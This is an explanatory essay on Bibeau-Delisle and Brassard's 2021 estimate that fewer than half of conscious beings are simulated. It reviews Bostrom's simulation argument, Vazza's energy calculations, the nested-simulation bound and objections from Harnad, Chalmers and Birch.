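# Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard on the probability of living in a simulation

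## Bostrom's argument that simulated people may vastly outnumber real ones

In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2021), published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, the computer scientists Alexandre Bibeau-Delisle and Gilles Brassard of the Université de Montréal estimate what fraction of all conscious beings live in computer simulations. They conclude that it is "very likely much under 50%", so we probably live in base reality, the level of reality that nobody is simulating. In the second half, they ask whether simulated people could keep anything secret from whoever runs the simulation. Brassard co-invented quantum cryptography, which uses quantum physics to protect messages. In March 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery named him and Charles Bennett of IBM joint winners of the 2025 Turing Award, according to IBM's *Bennett Receives A.M.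 Turing Award, Computing's Highest Honor* (2026).

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard were responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) asked what would follow if later generations had enormous computing power and used some of it to simulate their ancestors. He calls these simulations ancestor-simulations if they are detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. If many civilisations each ran many of them, most people with experiences like ours would be simulated, and it is hard to see why we should assume that we are exceptions.

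### The formula and its three outcomes

Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical law and limits on material and energy allow. His calculation uses three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that at least have some members with the interest and the means.
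- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

The simulated share, meaning the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The formula follows from counting the people in an average civilisation, where H people live before the posthuman stage. Each ancestor-simulation replays those H lives, so for every H original people there are, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. Dividing the number of simulated people by the total number of people cancels H and leaves a 1 in the denominator for the originals.

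Now suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand survives, that only one survivor in a thousand takes an interest, and that each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations. The product is 1,000 and the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. To bring the share down to a half, survival and interest together would have to be as rare as one in a billion. The larger N_I is, the rarer they must be. If N_I is huge, at least one of three things therefore has to be true:

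1. Almost no civilisation at our level becomes posthuman (f_P ≈ 0).
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_I ≈ 0).
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation (f_sim ≈ 1).

The most natural reading of the first outcome is extinction through some powerful and dangerous technology, though civilisations that stagnate or collapse would also fit it. Bostrom thinks a lack of interest in running ancestor-simulations among posthumans would be harder to explain than people suppose. A widespread belief that such simulations are wrong would not be enough, because a posthuman society would also have to stop the few who disagreed. Otherwise, nearly all posthumans would have to lose the desire to run them, whereas many humans would run them today if they could.

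The formula omits people with human-type experiences who are neither simulated nor born before the posthuman stage. The philosopher David Chalmers, who is broadly sympathetic to Bostrom, notes in *Online Appendices for Reality+* that an advanced civilisation might instead fill real planets with biological people, or with robots, whose lives resemble ours. Bostrom needs a further assumption to ensure that simulated people outnumber them. Chalmers regards several other flaws as minor because they change the figures by perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude, which a large enough N_I would offset.

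Bostrom argues for the three-way choice and does not assert that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's degree of belief "roughly evenly" among the three outcomes. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gave the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declined to put a number on it, partly because a number would suggest false precision. He also remarked that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which outcome is true, but disagree about which one it is. He thought many of them were overconfident.

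Bostrom's claim is more modest than Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard first make it sound. They introduce him alongside Elon Musk, who said in 2016 that the odds of our living in base reality were one in billions. Their opening summary of Bostrom is that we almost certainly live in a simulation unless societies tend to destroy themselves first. This omits the possibility that advanced societies survive but have no interest in running simulations, although they include it later in their equations. The omission matters because Bostrom could agree that we are probably real and attribute it to extinction or lack of interest. To refute him, a critic must describe a universe in which civilisations survive, run simulations of people, and still produce few simulated people. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard attempt this by arguing that simulations need far more computing power than Bostrom allows, especially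 once simulated people run simulations of their own.

### Why Bostrom expects simulations to be cheap

Bostrom's case for a huge N_I begins with an estimate of the computation needed to simulate the entire mental history of humankind. He cites estimates of the human brain's processing that run from about 10^14 operations per second, extrapolated from nervous tissue in the retina, to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Assuming 100 billion people, fifty years of life each and thirty million seconds in a year, he arrives at a total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second using only known nanotechnological designs. He concludes that such a machine could simulate all of human mental history in one second with less than a millionth of its power. His own figures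 multiply out to about ten times his total, which raises that share to about fifteen millionths at most. This doesn't affect his argument, which allows for errors of several orders of magnitude. A posthuman civilisation might also have a vast number of these machines.

Bostrom's hardware estimate is deliberately cautious. He mentions the physicist Seth Lloyd's upper bound of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer, which is far more than the planet-sized machine could perform, but does not use it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard start from Lloyd's limit. The two sides therefore agree that advanced civilisations could have enough raw power to simulate a great many brains, but disagree about everything else that a simulation has to contain.

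Bostrom's calculation covers only minds, but simulated people also need bodies and surroundings. Bostrom accepts that simulating a whole universe down to the quantum level is impossible without radically new physics, but he argues that simulators need only keep the people inside from noticing irregularities. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form, since we observe only a narrow band of their properties. Objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation, but their microscopic detail can be filled in when someone looks. What an observer sees through an electron microscope has to look plausible, but the observer usually can't check whether it is consistent with unobserved parts of the microscopic world.

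Simulators could also track what every simulated person believes, which would let them anticipate an observation and prepare for it. If someone noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the episode again. In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom compares this to computer games, which typically draw only what a player can see and sometimes generate the landscape as the player moves through it. He expects superintelligent AI to take such techniques much further.

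Bostrom makes an exception for computers. People build them to harness microscopic processes and then check the results, so a simulation may have to represent every computer in it continuously, down to the individual logic elements. In 2003 he did not consider this a problem, because all our computing power is negligible by posthuman standards. He concedes in a footnote that as we build more and faster machines, simulating them might take more computing power than simulating our nervous systems. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's reply centres on that requirement.

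### From a share to a probability

Bostrom needs a further assumption to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to how confident each of us should be of being simulated. He calls it a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence in being simulated should be x. For example, if you knew only that 90% of such people live in simulations, you should be 90% confident that you do.

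Bostrom illustrates the principle with an example in which some percentage of the population carries a sequence S in their "junk DNA". The sequence has no noticeable effects and no known correlation with any observable trait. If 30% of people carry it and you have never had your DNA sequenced, you should be 30% confident that you carry it. Carriers and non-carriers have different minds and lives, as any two people do, but none of those differences indicates whether you carry S. Bostrom claims the same reasoning applies to living in a simulation, as long as we cannot predict any difference between simulated and original experiences. He adds that if nearly everyone were in a simulation and everyone bet according to the principle, nearly everyone would win.

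The principle is narrower than the indifference principles that have a bad reputation in philosophy. It applies only when you are asking which observer you are and you know the proportions but nothing else that helps. It does not require splitting credence equally between rival theories merely because evidence is lacking.

Even so, the philosopher Brian Weatherson has questioned it. Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence includes the things around them. If so, someone looking at a real desk has evidence that a simulated counterpart lacks, even if their experiences are identical. Chalmers answers with a case in which a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just unknowingly taken a drug and are now hallucinating a perfectly normal scene. You seem to see a cat. Even if the cat is real, you should be only 50% confident that it is, because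 learning about the drug undercuts the evidence of your eyes. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to simulations. Chalmers grants that stronger indifference principles are controversial. He defends only a presumption, which a special reason to think oneself real could overturn.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard call this principle debatable, but they adopt it, as Bostrom does, because they see almost no way to treat the topic quantitatively without it. They regard the simulated share as a baseline, which we should then adjust for other evidence, such as the persistence of our world and its lack of inconsistencies. They concede that this adjustment would not let us avoid Bostrom's conclusion if simulated people really were so numerous, but they dispute his estimate of the share.

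### Whether a program could be conscious

This arithmetic matters only if simulated people have experiences. Bostrom assumes that they would, because he takes consciousness to depend on the structure of a system's computations, which silicon could carry as well as living cells. He calls this assumption substrate-independence. He needs only a weak version of it, that copying a brain's computational processes in fine detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would in fact produce experience. He does not claim that every program that behaves like a human being is conscious. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also accept that a simulation would produce experience if it perfectly reproduced the necessary biological processes and let intelligence arise from them. They distinguish this from preprogrammed artificial intelligence.

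The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad rejects the assumption in *12 Points on Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality*, a short comment on the 2021 paper. He defines computation as the manipulation of symbols by rules that apply to their shapes and ignore their meaning, which could be done with pencil and paper. A simulation, in his view, is a computation that we can interpret as a model of something in the world. A simulated ice cube may track a real one as closely as you like, and may even feel cold and wet to a person wearing goggles and gloves, but there is no ice and nothing melts. Harnad calls the idea that one might be part of such a simulation "simply incoherent" because it mistakes symbols that a real mind could interpret as a person for an actual person.

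Bostrom has to hold that experience is like addition, which a program really performs whatever machine it runs on, so that a program with the right structure really feels. Harnad has to hold that it is more like melting, which a program can describe but not do. The ice cube example shows that a simulation can lack a property of the thing it models, but it doesn't settle whether consciousness is such a property, which is what they dispute. The charge of incoherence also rests on a disputed assumption, since it holds only if symbols get all their meaning from an interpreter outside the computer, and Bostrom denies that they do.

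If Harnad is right, the simulated share is zero no matter how many computers anyone builds, and there are no simulated people to include in the 2021 calculation. Chalmers therefore thinks Bostrom should have listed the impossibility of conscious simulations among the possible outcomes. He finds the line between what Bostrom assumes and what he lists as an outcome "fairly arbitrary".

### Quantum computers and an unproved conjecture

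Bostrom counted operations per second and mentioned quantum computers only in passing. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think the development of quantum computers calls for another look at the whole idea. An ordinary, or classical, computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two. Describing the joint state of n qubits generally takes about 2^n numbers, so a classical computer needs to store about 10^15 numbers to keep track of fifty qubits in full, and each extra qubit doubles the count. Since matter obeys quantum mechanics, a classical computer simulating our world faithfully would apparently run out of memory almost at once.

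BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer with access to random numbers can solve efficiently with only a small chance of error. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard assume the unproven conjecture that the two classes differ (BQP ≠ BPP). More specifically, they assume that quantum computers could simulate our physics efficiently and that classical computers could not. They acknowledge that even quantum computers might be unable to do this, for instance if physics is not discrete at any scale.

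As of late 2026 nobody has proved the conjecture, although AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science that year. One reason it is hard to prove is that BQP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls in *Open No More* (2026). Separating BQP from BPP would therefore also separate PSPACE from BPP, which would be a major result in its own right. In *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications*, Goldin, Lombardi and Morimae (2026) study protocols for demonstrating a quantum computer's advantage to a classical checker. These protocols all still rely on unproved assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and a demonstration fails if its assumption is false.

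The evidence for the conjecture is nonetheless considerable. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, trace part of it to Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani, who in 1997 described a black box that quantum computers can exploit but classical ones cannot. Results about black boxes do not automatically apply to ordinary problems. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, describes three experiments, reported in July 2026, in which IBM's quantum computer outpaced classical machines. No experiment can rule out a better classical method that no one has found yet.

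One of the year's AI proofs confirmed a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, ruling out large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data. This caused a brief scare, with some people on social media taking it as the end of quantum computing's promise. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that he had never expected such speedups and that the proof has "zero effect" on the simulation of quantum physics, the case that matters here.

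Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's estimate would still hold if the conjecture were false, because their equations apply equally to classical worlds on classical computers. Their discussion of secrecy depends much more on the conjecture. In 1984 Bennett and Brassard published a way for two people to agree on a secret key using particles of light. Their method works because measuring an unknown quantum state disturbs it, so an eavesdropper leaves traces, as NSF's *Pioneers of quantum information science recognized with 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award* explains. Simulators who ran our world on a classical machine could copy everything in it without leaving traces.

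## How Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard reach a low probability

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard begin with figures that seem to strengthen Bostrom's case. Lloyd's limit allows a kilogram of matter to perform about 10^50 operations per second. They put the human brain at 10^16 operations per second, the top of the range they cite. If a civilisation learned to use one-billionth of Lloyd's limit, a computer with the mass of a brain, 1.4 kilograms, could simulate 1.4 × 10^25 brains in real time.

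### The one-level formula

The calculation uses five quantities and the concept of a mature civilisation, one that can use a sizeable part of the computing power that physics allows in matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R_Cal (brain ratio) | Number of human brains that one person in a mature civilisation could simulate in real time | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| f_Civ | Fraction of all individuals in a civilisation's history who have that much computing power | 0.5 |
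| f_Ded | Fraction of that power spent on simulating conscious beings | 0.2 |
| f_Eff (efficiency) | One divided by the number of physical operations needed for each simulated operation | 0.05 |
| C_Env (environment cost) | Computing power needed for a person's surroundings, divided by that needed for the person's mind | Unknown |

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest the values for f_Ded and f_Eff but give none for f_Civ, so 0.5 is an arbitrary choice for f_Civ. The brain ratio assumes that each mature person has one brain-sized computer. Some would have far more, but the argument holds as long as the average has a limit. One person might turn a planet into a computer, but nobody could do that to a cluster of galaxies, if only because signals cannot travel faster than light.

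For each real person in history, there are on average f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal simulated ones. The simulated share is therefore

f_Sim = (f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal) / (1 + f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal)

This formula has the same form as Bostrom's and leads to the same choice between his three outcomes. In the example, the product is 1.4 × 10^24, so the share is less than one part in 10^24 below 1. For the share to fall to a half, f_Civ × f_Ded would have to be about 7 × 10^-26.

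Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard accept that this follows from the formula, but they think the formula is too simple. It includes the computation needed to simulate minds but not the world around them, and it assumes that every computer is perfectly efficient.

### What the surroundings cost

With both corrections, the number of simulated people for each real person becomes

(f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal × f_Eff) / (1 + C_Env)

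The 1 in the denominator represents the computation needed to simulate the mind. Efficiency alone makes little difference, since it only reduces 1.4 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^22. Real people would be as numerous as simulated ones only if simulating a person's surroundings took about 7 × 10^22 times as much computation as simulating the person's mind.

Bostrom argues that simulating people's surroundings would take little computation, partly because human senses take in only about 10^8 bits per second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard reply that this figure measures how much information reaches the senses, not how much computation is needed to find information that would fool everyone consistently and respect the known laws of physics. They compare Bostrom's reasoning to thinking that chess must be easy to solve because a game has only three possible results.

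The comparison with chess shows that a short answer can take a great deal of computing. It doesn't establish that simulating our surroundings would, and it gives no value for C_Env. Someone solving chess also has to find the correct answer, while in Bostrom's account simulators only need answers that look right to the people inside.

The computing power a simulation needs also depends on its purpose. Simulators who wanted entertainment or tourism would choose the simplest physics that allowed intelligent life. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard doubt that we live in such a world, because by Lloyd's limit the matter in a brain could perform about 10^34 times as many operations as the brain does. A designer trying to save computing power would be unlikely to choose such physics. Simulators doing social research or strategic planning would want a simulation much like their own world, so that what they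 learned would apply there.

The simulators would not have enough computing power to copy that world in full. If simulating matter takes as many operations as the matter could itself perform, simulating the 1.4 kilograms of a brain would take 10^34 times as many operations as the mind it supports. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard therefore expect a simulation of variable detail, which approximates the physics while nobody is paying close attention and computes it in full when somebody runs an experiment that depends on it. Bostrom proposed something similar, but they disagree with him about how much computing the detailed parts would need.

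A simulation of this kind could explain why we have found no aliens, a puzzle known as Fermi's paradox. An advanced civilisation could build self-copying probes that search the galaxy within perhaps a few million years, yet we have never seen one. If the physics far from Earth is too simplified for life to arise there, no one exists there to send probes. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest that this may be the most convincing argument that we live in a simulation, although their other arguments count against it.

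The computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye (2024), writing in the French magazine *Pour la Science*, objects to this argument by asking why simulators who left out aliens to save computing power would include more than a hundred billion other stars in our galaxy, and some two trillion galaxies. His objection is much weaker if distant stars need only a crude representation, as Bostrom supposes. A bigger problem for the argument is that the absence of aliens has other explanations. Life may be rare, or civilisations may usually die out before they can build probes. In that second case, f_Civ is tiny and there are fewer simulated people.

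### Vazza's figures

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza of the University of Bologna has estimated what simulating our surroundings would take. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that processing information requires energy. He uses a result from black hole physics to work out how much information a region of space can hold, then calculates the least energy needed to encode it. He considers three simulations:

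- **The visible universe in full detail.** This would need 3.5 × 10^124 bits, down to a scale of about 10^-33 centimetres. Encoding them would take roughly 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe.
- **The Earth in full detail.** This would need 9.8 × 10^74 bits. Encoding them would take about as much energy as converting a whole star cluster, with the mass of 330,000 suns, into energy. Each further step of the simulation would cost about as much again.
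- **The Earth in less detail.** This would need 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and the Sun gives off enough energy to encode them in about two minutes.

Vazza bases the resolution of the third simulation on neutrinos, particles that pass through the Earth almost unhindered. To reproduce the most energetic ones detected, he argues, a simulation must resolve distances of about 10^-21 centimetres and advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Starting it would take a modest amount of energy, but even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that physics allows, would need between 4 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds to run each simulated second. This is about 1.4 million to 100 million years, although Vazza's conversion of the lower figure is ten times too high.

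He also tries a longer time step, equal to the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. Simulating one second then takes between forty seconds and about three hours, but requires power comparable to that of a quasar, one of the brightest objects in the universe. He argues that quantum computers would not help because his limits apply to any physical device. He concludes that no universe with our physics could simulate ours, though one with very different physical constants might.

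Vazza's figures are for a more detailed simulation than the one Bostrom had in mind. Even the less detailed Earth includes every cubic centimetre of the planet's interior, at the same resolution, all the time. Divided among eight billion people, the resources needed to run it come to about 5 × 10^56 times those needed for each person's mind, so simulated people would be vanishingly rare if simulations had to work this way. Bostrom replied that critiques which assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point".

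Others have made the same objection at greater length. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, argues that a simulation only has to support consistent and convincing experience, and that nobody knows the minimum needed to do that. *Frontiers in Physics*, which published Vazza's paper, later published a commentary on it by Edge and Brown (2026). In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a Simulism post announcing the commentary, they argue that simulators need to compute only what a satellite will record, not the planet below it.

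Vazza had anticipated this reply. He wrote that if many people share a world and do experiments in it, their experiences will agree only if the simulators maintain a consistent model of that world, which soon becomes as demanding as his simulated Earth. Simulism objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. In a Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) joked that the two sides could keep telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and he stood by his paper.

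Vazza's critics are right that his neutrino calculation doesn't set a minimum for the computation a simulation needs. Detectors record few neutrino events, and simulators might invent plausible records without tracking each neutrino through the Earth. But the critics have no estimate of how much computation it would take to keep all such records consistent with one another and with the laws that physicists test. Vazza's figures therefore support Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's claim that simulating everything in full detail would take too much computation, but we don't know how much a variable-detail simulation would take. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard acknowledge that they could not reach their conclusion from the one-level formula, even with the computation for the environment included, so they also rely on nested simulations.

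### Why nesting lowers the share

If simulators want a world that resembles their own, the people in it will eventually build powerful computers and run simulations too. The simulators can't fake working computers as they might fake a distant star, so they have to supply the computing power themselves. When a simulated civilisation matures, its simulation therefore slows down unless the simulators devote more power to it. The people inside would not notice, since their clocks and thoughts would slow down together.

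This puts a minimum on the environment cost. A fraction f_Civ of the simulated people have mature computing power, each with enough to simulate R_Cal brains. By definition, they spend a fraction f_Ded of it on simulations of their own. Averaged over everyone in the simulation, the cost is at least

C_Env ≥ f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal

which is 1.4 × 10^24 in the example. The level ratio, f_Pop, is the population of one level of simulation divided by that of the level which runs it:

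f_Pop = (f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal × f_Eff) / (1 + C_Env)

The denominator is now larger than f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal, which also appears in the numerator. Cancelling it leaves f_Pop < f_Eff. With the example's efficiency of 0.05, each simulated level has less than 5% of the population of the level that runs it.

The brain ratio cancels because faster computers increase both the computing power available to simulators and the amount needed to simulate each person. If R_Cal were a thousand times larger, each mature person could do a thousand times as much simulating, but mature people inside the simulation would also have computers a thousand times as powerful, and running those would use up the gain. The fraction f_Civ cancels in the same way, so the arbitrary choice of 0.5 doesn't affect the limit.

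The limit is lower still if simulated people use all their computing power, for whatever purpose. Simulating each person's environment then takes at least f_Civ × R_Cal times as much computing as simulating a mind, or 7 × 10^24 times as much in the example. The level ratio is therefore less than f_Ded × f_Eff, which is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. For each real person, mature civilisations can supply enough useful computing for 7 × 10^22 minds, but each simulated person needs at least a hundred times that much once the simulation includes everyone's computers. Four-fifths of the added computing has nothing to do with simulations.

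People in the simulations may run simulations, and so on down, but these further levels add few people. If 100 billion people live in base reality and the level ratio is 1%, there are a billion people on the first simulated level, ten million on the second and 100,000 on the third. The total is a geometric series:

N_total = N_0 × (1 + f_Pop + f_Pop² + …) ≤ N_0 / (1 − f_Pop)

Here N_0 is the number of people in base reality. Real people make up at least 1 − f_Pop of the total, so the simulated share is at most f_Pop. Each level has less computing power than the one above, so the number of levels is finite, but summing the infinite series gives an upper limit. In the example, almost everyone was simulated according to the one-level formula, but with the nested formula at most 1% of people are.

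Nested simulations add simulated people on the deeper levels, but they also greatly reduce the number on the first level, because the simulators have to support all the simulated computers too.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard give two reasons for putting the limit below 50%. First, an efficiency above one half would require fewer than two physical operations for each simulated one, which they think would be "quite an achievement" for a quantum computer. Second, they don't need to estimate efficiency if simulated civilisations use no more computing power for simulations than for all their other computing. The computing needed to simulate the environment is then at least twice f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal, which keeps the level ratio below one half.

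The second reason matters because simulators might avoid some of the efficiency losses that build up from level to level. In a footnote to their August 2020 preprint, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard note that simulators could do this by intercepting a nested simulation and running it directly on their own computers, but say the efficiency would still be below 1. That limit alone would allow a simulated share well above a half. But if f_Ded is 0.2, the tighter limit would be only 20% even with perfect efficiency.

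A lower level could have more people than the one above it at a given moment if it ran slowly enough, though it would still have fewer over its whole history. It would also be less secure, because civilisations could rise and fall on the higher levels within one simulated lifetime, and a shutdown at any level would end every simulation below it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard take the fact that our world still exists as some evidence that we are not many levels down.

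### What the result depends on

In the published paper, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard list four assumptions:

1. Quantum computers can simulate our physics efficiently and classical computers cannot.
2. Simulated civilisations can create simulations of their own once they have the technology.
3. On average, intelligent beings behave the same way whether they are real or simulated.
4. Without further evidence, the simulated share is a good estimate of the probability that we live in a simulation.

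The share of people who are simulated is low because, under the second and third assumptions, mature people make up as large a proportion of the population in simulations as in base reality. If simulators stopped most simulations before they reached that proportion, they would avoid the computation needed to simulate so many mature people, and the limit would not hold. Under the fourth assumption, Bostrom's indifference principle, the share of people who are simulated gives the baseline probability of living in a simulation.

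Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard compare their formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying mostly unknown factors. Delahaye makes the same comparison and concludes that the formula allows almost any outcome, depending on the values chosen. He thinks it may take centuries to find credible values. That judgement is fair for the general formula, in which C_Env could be almost anything, but less fair for the upper limit, which needs no value for R_Cal or f_Civ. Uncertainty about those two is no reason to reject the limit, though one can still dispute its assumptions. Delahaye calls these assumptions fairly natural and accepts that they lead to a low probability.

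The 1% figure is less secure than the 50% limit because Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard offer 0.2 and 0.05 only as plausible values and do not derive them. The preprint contains the argument about nesting and both upper limits, but not this example or the list of assumptions. Discover's report on the preprint, *This Equation Calculates the Chances We Live in a Computer Simulation* (2020), gave only the one-level formula. It presented two options, that we are simulated or that advanced civilisations devote almost none of their computers' capacity to simulating brains. This is Bostrom's argument, which Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard had put in their own notation in order to challenge it.

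## Where the estimates part and what would decide between them

The limit on the share of people who are simulated holds only if simulated people eventually use as much computing power as the people who simulate them. If simulators stop their simulations early, or have far more computing power than the people they simulate, simulated people could vastly outnumber real ones.

### Whether simulators let civilisations mature

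Bostrom noted in 2003 that nested simulations might be a problem. He wrote that simulating even one posthuman civilisation could be "prohibitively expensive", in which case we should expect our simulators to end the simulation when we are about to become posthuman. His ancestor-simulations need only run until then.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard infer from the same expense that there are few simulated people. They don't work out what happens if simulators stop early, but their equation covers the case. Keep the values from the earlier example, and suppose that every simulation ends before anyone inside has mature computing power. Suppose also that simulating a person's surroundings takes 100 times as much computing as simulating the person's mind. The number of simulated people for each real one is then

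(0.5 × 0.2 × 1.4 × 10^25 × 0.05) / (1 + 100) ≈ 7 × 10^20

The result would change even if simulators used almost all their simulating power for long simulations. If they used 10^-20 of it for short ones, there would be about seven simulated people for each real one, so about 87% of people would be simulated.

The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but the argument also works with a much higher one. If everyone in the simulation had a computer as powerful as a million brains, the environment cost would rise to about a million, and there could still be 7 × 10^16 simulated people for each real one. Short simulations threaten the low estimate unless the environment cost of a world like ours, which has no mature computers, approaches 7 × 10^22, the break-even figure from the one-level formula. Nobody knows whether it does in a simulation of variable detail. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's argument about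 nesting seemed to make this question unnecessary, but the question matters again if simulations can be stopped early.

Simulators would have a strong motive to stop a simulation early. In the example, simulating one mature person's computer takes as much computing power as simulating 1.4 × 10^25 minds. That power could support about 1.4 × 10^23 people in a world like ours, over a trillion times as many as have ever lived. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think that a very slow simulation would be much less useful, and that most simulators would rather simulate fewer people faster. Stopping before the stage that needs so much computing power would keep the simulation fast without reducing the number of people in it.

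Their best reply is that serious simulations, for social research or planning, would resemble the simulators' own world. A mature civilisation's affairs depend heavily on its science and technology, so a simulation with different technological possibilities would soon diverge from it. Simulators who want to study their own present therefore have a good reason to let a simulation mature, but those who want to study their past do not. For example, a historian studying the causes of a war needs the right physics but can stop the simulation when the war begins.

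Early stopping is compatible with Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's assumption that real and simulated people behave alike on average. People in a short simulation may behave just as real people did at the same point in their history, and would have built the same computers if the simulation had continued. But early stopping contradicts the use of one value of f_Civ for everybody, because in the example half of all real people have mature computing power and nobody in a short simulation does.

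Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's remaining defence is that only the average matters. They imagine real beings who kill everyone they meet and turn all available matter into quantum computers for running simulations, while simulated beings do neither. Simulated people would then be the majority. But the average is taken over all of space and time, and even over different laws of physics, and they think such extreme cases contribute too little to change the result.

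Whether that is true depends on how we average across civilisations. Their formula for the overall simulated share weights each civilisation by its total population, real and simulated. This weighting correctly gives the fraction of all conscious beings who are simulated, but it gives the most weight to the civilisations that simulate the most people. If only one civilisation in a billion runs short simulations, but uses all its simulating power for them, and every civilisation has the same number of real people, there are still 7 × 10^11 simulated people for each real person overall. Averaging this way therefore doesn't support the low estimate. For that estimate to hold with an environment cost of 100, short simulations would have to use less than about one part in 10^21 of all simulating power.

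So I don't think any of these replies answers the point. Unless simulating a world like ours takes an extreme amount of computing power, we are back to something close to Bostrom's original choice, in which either almost nobody runs short simulations or almost everyone lives in one. Bostrom wrote that if simulators would probably stop a simulation before its people became posthuman, our best hope is that posthumans have no interest in running ancestor-simulations.

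### Whether every level has the same computing power

Even if simulations run to maturity, the 1% limit requires mature people inside them to have as much computing power each as their simulators. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard acknowledge that their quantities could vary from level to level, but they use averages and treat the levels as similar. If each simulator has k times as much computing power as each mature simulated person, the limit on the level ratio becomes

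f_Pop < k × f_Ded × f_Eff

Setting k = 1 gives the 1% in the example. With k = 100, there could be as many simulated people as real ones, and with k = 10,000, 100 times as many. The true numbers might be much lower than these upper limits, but a limit of 100 to one gives us no reason to think that we are real.

Conservation of computation does not by itself limit the fraction of people who are simulated. If each unit of computation can produce at most C units of simulated computation, where C is less than 1, then at least 1 − C of all computation takes place in base reality, however many levels there are. This limit resembles Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's and needs no assumptions about how civilisations behave, but it applies to operations, not people. With k = 10,000, the first simulated level could have 1% of the computing power of base reality and 100 times as many people. Simulators who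 approximate the surroundings, or who simulate only a small region, also get more people for the same computation. To turn a limit on computation into a limit on people, one has to assume that each person takes the same amount of computation on every level, and that assumption is in dispute.

The physicist David Wolpert denies that lower levels must be weaker. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, he proves that a universe containing a suitable computer could simulate itself, including the computer. However, the proof assumes a computer that can keep adding memory without limit, so it does not apply to simulators with finite computing power. Wolpert does not ask whether known physics allows such a computer.

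As evidence that the levels are similar, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that our physics allows far more computation than our brains need. But in a simulation of variable detail, the simulators have to perform that computation only when we use it. A high theoretical limit therefore adds very little to their computing load as long as our machines fall far short of it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch raises a more basic difficulty in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* (2012). He asks why people who might be simulated should trust their physics to describe the simulators' world. Bostrom's argument requires that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computers but no good evidence that our own hands are physically real. Birch finds no good reason to trust the first kind of evidence and doubt the second.

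He adapts Bostrom's DNA example. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence S, but also that only non-carriers can rely on the figure they hear. If you are a carrier, the true share could be almost anything, so it is far from clear that you should be at least 60% confident of carrying S. Similarly, our estimates of what computers can do are sure to describe the simulators' world only if we are not in a simulation.

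A simulated computer arguably sets at least a minimum, since the machine running it must be as powerful as the one it simulates. Birch replies that simulators could make powerful computers merely appear to exist by simulating a single observer's experiences, and might even enjoy giving simulated people more permissive laws of physics than their own. This reply is convincing for machines that exist only in our calculations, such as Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. It is less convincing for the computers we use every day and whose results we check, but those are much too weak to support either side's estimate.

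Birch says his objection would be answered by a reason to believe that real and simulated experience are equally good guides to the limits of computation. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard offer such a reason when they argue that useful simulations resemble the simulators' world. Their argument covers simulations made for research into the simulators' own society, but not those made for amusement or for a purpose we can't guess.

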